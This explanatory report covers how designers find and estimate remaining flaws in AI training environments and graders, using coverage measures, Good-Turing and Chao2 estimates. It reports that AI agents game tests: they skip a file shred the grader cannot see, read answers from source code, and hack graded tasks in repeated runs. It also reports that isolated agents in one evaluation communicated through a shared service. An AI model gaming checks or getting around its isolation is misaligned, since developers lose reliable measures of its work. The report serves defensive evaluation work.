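Some flaws can't be repaired in the grader. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must shred a file, which means overwriting its contents several times before deleting it so that nobody can recover them. An agent can skip the overwriting and just delete the file. The grader runs in a container with no access to the underlying disk, so it can only check that the file is gone, which is true in either case.

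In symbols, let *o* be everything the grader can observe. If an honest run *h* and a dishonest run *d* leave the same traces, then *o*(*h*) = *o*(*d*), and any grader *R* has to give them the same reward:

*R*(*o*(*h*)) = *R*(*o*(*d*))

Making the rule stricter or looser would only make the grader reject both or accept both, so the designers have to change what the grader can observe, for instance by giving it access to the disk, or change the task.

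In another terminal task, the agent was supposed to capture a program's network traffic and list the addresses it contacted. One attacker read the addresses in the program's source code instead. Its list was correct, and the grader checked only the list. Changing the task would probably be enough here. If the program chose its addresses at random each time it started, the source code would no longer contain the answer.

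Dan and colleagues can stop an agent from downloading a fix during the test, but it is harder to deal with a model that remembers the fix from training. The fixes for SWE-bench Pro's tasks were public before developers trained the models now tested on them, and a model that remembers a fix can submit exactly the same patch as one that works it out.

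## How much of an environment a search covers

A search may stop finding flaws because none are left or because it can't find the ones that remain. Testers can't tell which from the list of flaws alone, so they also measure how much of the environment the search has covered. This measurement depends heavily on what they choose to count.

### Four measures

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. State coverage is the share of reachable states that the tests visit. Testers can also add errors to the program on purpose, called fault seeding, and measure the share that the tests catch. Discovery probability is the chance that the next test will reveal something no earlier test did.

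| Measure | A good result | What it can still miss in the courier's world |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | Every line runs | Flaw D, because a repeated delivery runs the same lines as a first delivery |
| State coverage | The courier visits every cell with every possible load | Flaw C, because this description of the state leaves out the step number |
| Seeded faults caught | The tests catch every planted error | Real flaws that differ from the planted ones |
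| Discovery probability | New behaviour has become very rare | Behaviour that the tester's method almost never produces |

Code coverage can be measured in several ways. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a report on the networking program Avahi in which the same tests covered 76.7% of lines, 72.4% of functions and 79.2% of regions (roughly, branches). In most programs, tests can't reach 100% coverage because some code can't run on any input.

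State coverage depends heavily on how the state is described. The courier's position and load have 400 combinations, and a long random search might visit them all. Adding the step number gives 80,000 combinations, and recording where every parcel lies gives about a trillion. The same tests could therefore cover 100% of the states under the first description and almost none under the last.

Seeded faults have an advantage over both, because they also test the oracle. As *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out, code coverage can't measure how good an oracle is. If the courier's designers deleted the check that there are always five parcels, the tests would still run the same code but would no longer catch a seeded copying fault.

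The share of seeded faults caught also gives a rough idea of how many real ones remain. Suppose a search catches 40 of 50 seeded faults, or 80%, and also finds 12 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as seeded ones, there are about 15, and three are left. That is a large assumption, since people seed the kinds of fault they can think of. For example, Gou and Lu's comparison of records caught every fault they seeded, but it can't detect faults inside the environment.

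### Code coverage and bugs

A test can't find a bug in code that it never runs, but otherwise the link between coverage and bugs is fairly weak. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) found no fundamental reason why maximizing coverage should find bugs, and recommended comparing fuzzers mainly by the bugs they discover. In *UNIFUZZ* (2020), most rank correlations between line coverage and the number of distinct bugs were below 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. On one program, the fuzzer MOPT covered the most code, but another fuzzer, QSYM, found the most bugs.

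The largest set of evidence comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects in short sessions, usually once a day. Shirai and colleagues studied about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects. For part of the data, they could match bug reports to the coverage before and after the session that found each bug.

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
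|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Stayed the same | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

These percentages are easy to misread because few sessions find a bug, even when coverage rises. After a project's first 25 sessions, the median detection rate was 2.19%. Combining that rate with the table implies that a session finds a bug about 5% of the time when coverage rises and 0.7% when it stays the same, so rising coverage is still a useful sign.

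It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from coverage itself. Bugs turned up more often in sessions where coverage fell than in sessions where it stayed the same, probably because developers had just added code, which lowers the percentage covered and brings new bugs. In one project, mbedtls, coverage fell almost continuously because the program kept growing, while the number of lines that ran hardly changed.

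The share of projects in which a session found a bug fell from 36% in the first session to 20% in the second. It dropped below 5% by the 26th session, then stayed near 2% for thousands more. The projects changed between sessions, so the later bugs may have been in new code. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study that traced 77% of bugs found by fuzzing to recent changes. Designers who repair or extend an environment should therefore expect to search it again, even if the last search had stopped finding flaws.

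### Estimating the chance of something new

Testers need a total to calculate code or state coverage, but nobody knows how many states or behaviours a large environment has. They can estimate discovery probability without a total, using the tests they have already run.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, to estimate how likely the next message was to use a key they hadn't seen. Good published the analysis in 1953, and ecologists have since used it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing by treating each test as a captured animal and each program behaviour as a species.

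Suppose a tester runs *n* tests and each shows one behaviour. Now pick any of them and imagine that it had come last. It would have been a discovery only if none of the others had shown the same behaviour, which means that the behaviour turned up exactly once. If *f*₁ behaviours turned up exactly once, then *f*₁ of the *n* tests would have been discoveries in last place. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore

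discovery probability ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

For example, suppose a tester runs 10,000 random episodes of the courier's world and records a short description of each episode's final state. If 50 of these states appear exactly once, the estimate is 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%, so about one in 200 later episodes should end in a state the tester hasn't seen.

The algebra gives the same answer. If behaviour *i* has probability *p*ᵢ in each test, the expected number of behaviours that turn up exactly once is

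*n* × Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by *n* gives Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the chance that behaviour *i* first appears in test *n*, so the sum is the expected discovery probability after *n* − 1 tests. After *n* tests the true probability is slightly lower, so the estimate is too high on average by at most 1/*n*.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks this with simulated code-breaking. In the first 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, which gave an estimated 40.1% chance (802/2,000) that the next message would use a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that hadn't appeared in the first 2,000.

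A single estimate can be off by more than that when the probabilities are unfavourable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any set of probabilities. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *n*)

For 10,000 episodes, this bound is about 5.1 percentage points, ten times the estimate. Reducing it to half a point would take about a million episodes. Typical errors are much smaller, but a designer who needs a guarantee has to run many more episodes.

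The same caution applies to *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026), which uses *f*₁ / *n* to decide whether software is ready for release. The estimate, which the paper calls a conservative upper bound, is one only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of individual runs.

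The result also depends on which differences count as new. If the courier's tester recorded the position of every parcel, almost every episode would end in a unique state and the estimate would be near 100%. The estimate would soon be zero if the tester recorded only whether the episode crashed. Both figures would be correct because they measure different things, so a designer who quotes one has to state what the tester recorded.

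### When no test has failed

Often the tester only wants to know about failures, and there haven't been any. If each test fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. After 10,000 tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it is below 0.03%.

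The rule covers only failures that the oracle detects. Suppose the courier's designers fix the crash in flaw A and then run a million random episodes without another crash. They can be confident that fewer than 3 episodes in a million crash, but the grader may have rewarded repeated deliveries in many of those episodes.

Both calculations also assume that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. In practice, people watch the estimate and stop when it looks low enough, which makes them more likely to stop when it is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound that remains valid however often the tester checks the estimate.

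Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose a tester bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least 1%. In a simplified version, each test that finds no new kind of failure multiplies the tester's money by 1.01, and each test that finds one multiplies it by 0.01. If the claim is true, the tester can't expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 times the original stake. So if the money reaches that level, the tester can reject the claim. If no new kinds of failure appear, this takes 302 tests, almost the same as under the rule of three.

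New kinds of failure are common early in testing, so this gambler would soon lose all their money. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting points so that a later period with few new kinds of failure can still count. On records of real sessions with coding agents, their bounds were tighter than those from a Good-Turing estimate adjusted for repeated checks.

### Searches that learn from their results

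Good-Turing assumes that every test has the same chance of showing a given behaviour. Feedback breaks this assumption. In the earlier calculation for flaw A, the chance of reaching the crash rose from 1 in 160,000 per attempt to 1 in 20 once the fuzzer had saved a run with three parcels. After that, an estimate of this chance from the early tests would have been thousands of times too low.

Böhme initially found this problem manageable. He ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer with feedback, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on. But three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer uses feedback, and that reaching a given level of safety might take orders of magnitude longer than the estimate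 implies. The paper proposed new estimators that allow for the changing probabilities.

One suggested remedy is to wait until the number of pieces of code that have run in exactly one test equals the number that have run in exactly two, on the theory that feedback no longer helps much by then. This rule is only a hypothesis until there are results from a plan to test it, which Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They intend to compare fuzzers with and without feedback, and to use artificial programs in which every piece of code is known to be reachable.

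### Code that runs in blocks

A second problem biases the estimate in the opposite direction. One test usually runs many pieces of code, and pieces that depend on each other tend to appear together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which four pieces of code have run exactly once after 99 tests. The Good-Turing estimate is then 4/99, or about 4%. The 100th test takes a rare path through roughly a thousand new pieces, which brings the count to 1,021. The estimate jumps to 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is too large to be a probability because it is actually an estimate of how many new pieces the next test will run.

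Their correction is to count tests instead of pieces of code. If *Y* is the number of tests that contain at least one piece seen nowhere else, then

discovery probability ≈ *Y* / *n*

In the example, this gives 2/99 before the rare path and 3/100 after it. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who waited for the estimate to fall below a chosen level wasted about a seventh as much time.

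Environments need the same correction, because an episode of the courier's world passes through up to 200 states. Suppose the tester had recorded every state in each episode, and the 50 states seen only once all came from two unusual episodes. Good-Turing would still give 0.5%, but the corrected estimate is 2/10,000, or 0.02%.

Dependence between states makes the Good-Turing estimate too high, while feedback makes it too low. A search that uses feedback in an environment with long episodes has both errors, and they may not cancel out. In tests with feedback, Lee and Böhme still reduced the error by up to a factor of ten.

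### The cost of each further bug

A tester who isn't satisfied with the estimate can keep searching, but further progress takes much more computing power. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used data from almost 300 programs and more than four years of processor time to study how much extra machines help. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines. Finding more bugs in the same time took far more, because each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines. A tester might need to double the machines for every new bug found in a day's testing.

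Suppose the first bug appears once in 1,000 tests, the second once in 2,000, the third once in 4,000, and so on. A thousand tests will probably reveal the first, but each later bug takes about twice as many tests as the one before, so the tenth takes about 512,000. The later bugs take more tests because they are rarer, not because the search has become less efficient.

In another of Böhme and Falk's examples, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines and finds five more with 100 times as many. Finding the next five would take another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines. These estimates are optimistic, because the researchers assumed that machines share their discoveries instantly. They also simulated the larger numbers of machines by rescaling the times in their recorded runs.

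This means that environment designers can check for known flaws after every change, since the checks take little compute. It also means that once a random search has slowed down, doubling its compute will rarely add much. Changing the generator or improving the oracle usually helps more.

### Applying an estimator to an attacker

The same statistics work for language-model attackers. The tester can count the tasks that an attacker hacks in repeated runs, instead of behaviours in a program. Chao2, another method from ecology, then estimates how many more tasks the attacker would eventually hack.

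Rajan's three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 provide suitable data. The model hacked 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, for a total of 85 successes. It hacked 35 tasks in at least one run and 29 in at least two, so it hacked 6 tasks exactly once. To reach 85 successes, it must have hacked 8 of the other 29 tasks twice and 21 three times.

To see how Chao2 works, suppose that each of the harder tasks has the same chance *p* of being hacked in any run. Over three runs, the chances are

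never: (1 − *p*)³  once: 3*p*(1 − *p*)²  twice: 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The ratio of twice to once is *p*/(1 − *p*), and the ratio of once to never is three times as large. Here the first ratio is 8/6, so the second should be about 4. With 6 tasks hacked once, that leaves 6/4, or 1.5, that the attacker could hack but never did. For *m* runs, with *S* tasks hacked at least once, *Q*₁ exactly once and *Q*₂ exactly twice, the general formula gives

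*S* + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂) = 35 + (2/3) × 36/16 = 36.5

This estimate is this report's own calculation from the counts Rajan published. It suggests that three runs found nearly all the tasks this attacker could hack under these conditions, and that the attacker could not hack about 12 of the 49 even with more runs.

The 36.5 is best read as a lower limit. If every task had the same chance of being hacked, the model would have hacked only three or four tasks in all three runs, but it hacked 21. That chance clearly differs a great deal between tasks, and Chao2 can't detect tasks where it is very small. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only three runs and a handful of tasks in each group.

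The estimate also applies only to this attacker with this information. Even with a perfect estimate of what the older Claude Sonnet 4 could eventually hack, the designers would still have had to guess what its successor could hack.

### Sampling and seeking

These estimates all describe what would happen if the tester kept testing in the same way. Böhme limits the claim to the fuzzer's own search space. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas add that how often a fuzzer hits a bug depends on its input generator and does not measure how often users will hit it. Agents in training are a harder case than users, because they change their behaviour to get more reward.

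Suppose an exploit requires one particular sequence of ten actions, with six actions to choose from at each step. There are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences. A tester who tries one random sequence per episode has only a 1.6% chance of hitting the right one in a million episodes. If it never turns up, the rule of three gives a correct upper bound of 3 in a million on its probability per episode.

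If each correct action earns a little reward and the learning agent remembers what worked, it needs six attempts on average to find the first action, six more for the second, and so on, or about 60 in total. The tester's bound still holds for random play, but it is useless for predicting this agent. The learner would not have this advantage without rewards along the way, so the danger depends on how the environment gives rewards.

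Flaw D gives reward at every repetition. A random courier will sometimes deliver a parcel twice, but the chance that it repeats the two actions 90 times in a row is 1 in 36⁹⁰, a number with 141 digits. Random testing will almost certainly never show a score of 91, though a trained courier could reach it in almost every episode.

Li and colleagues can adjust their bound when the tested tasks differ from those in use, but this requires knowing how they differ. For an agent that is still learning, the behaviour that matters doesn't exist yet at the time of the test.

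Testing with a reward-seeking agent helps but doesn't make the estimates reliable. The 20 agents that Fuchs and colleagues trained separately on NHL 26 found only two scoring patterns. Neither pattern appeared exactly once, so Good-Turing and Chao2 would have estimated that nothing was missing. RAID then found at least eight more.

The estimates were probably close to right for a 21st agent trained in the same way, which would most likely have found one of the two patterns again. But if developers had fixed those two, a different strategy would have earned the most reward, and the next agent would have switched to one of the other exploits. Agreement among agents that all seek the highest reward mostly shows which exploit earns the most.

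### Do attackers of the same generation find the same exploits?

Language-model attackers may seem to avoid this problem because the agents that developers want to evaluate are also language models, often trained on much the same text. If models of the same generation share a repertoire of exploits, a task that resists a current attacker should resist other current agents too.

Some evidence supports this. Nogueira and colleagues found that different models tend to make the same mistakes when they write code. Shared blind spots weaken differential testing, but they would help here because the evaluated agent would overlook the same flaws as the attacker.

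Older fuzzers offer a weak analogy. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023) reports a similarity above 0.99 between the coverage scores of two fuzzers built on the same architecture, compared with about 0.93 for pairs that included LibFuzzer, which is built differently. However, the scores measure how much code each fuzzer covered, so two fuzzers could match closely while covering different parts. Lists of positive numbers also tend to look similar on this similarity measure, even when they have little in common.

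More direct evidence is less encouraging. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 succeeded about three times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro when the attacking models saw only the task. Both models were in use in 2026, though they are not exactly the same age. Designers who had tested only with Gemini would have missed most of what Opus could do. Giving the models access to the grader's code closed most of the gap. They therefore seem similarly able to exploit a flaw once they can see it, but Opus seems much better at guessing that one exists.

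Success rates don't show whether the models used the same exploits. A better test would give several current models the same tasks, information and number of attempts, then check what share of one model's exploits the others also found. Rajan's attacks can't serve as this test because the attackers are all Claude models. The published records of three models attacking terminal tasks would allow a rough version of it.

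Even if an attacker and an agent in training have the same repertoire, the attacker can miss exploits that the agent finds, because the agent makes far more attempts. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit in any attempt. An attacker with three attempts has about a 0.3% chance of finding it. An agent that makes 10,000 attempts is almost certain to find it, and the reward then makes the agent more likely to use the exploit again.

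Some gaps matter even without an attacker. Rajan tested scientific graders with corrupted outputs, and one accepted a map whose values were all too large by a factor of 1.34. An honest agent that made the same scaling error would pass.

If several of the strongest current models fail to exploit a task, given at least as much information as the evaluated agent and a similar number of attempts, that is good evidence that current agents won't exploit it. The evidence doesn't cover stronger models, and environments often stay in use after those arrive.

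### Where the environment ends

These figures also depend on what the tester counts as part of the environment. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations communicated through a shared software service, according to the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A search limited to the tasks and their grader could have reached full coverage by any of the four measures without testing that service.
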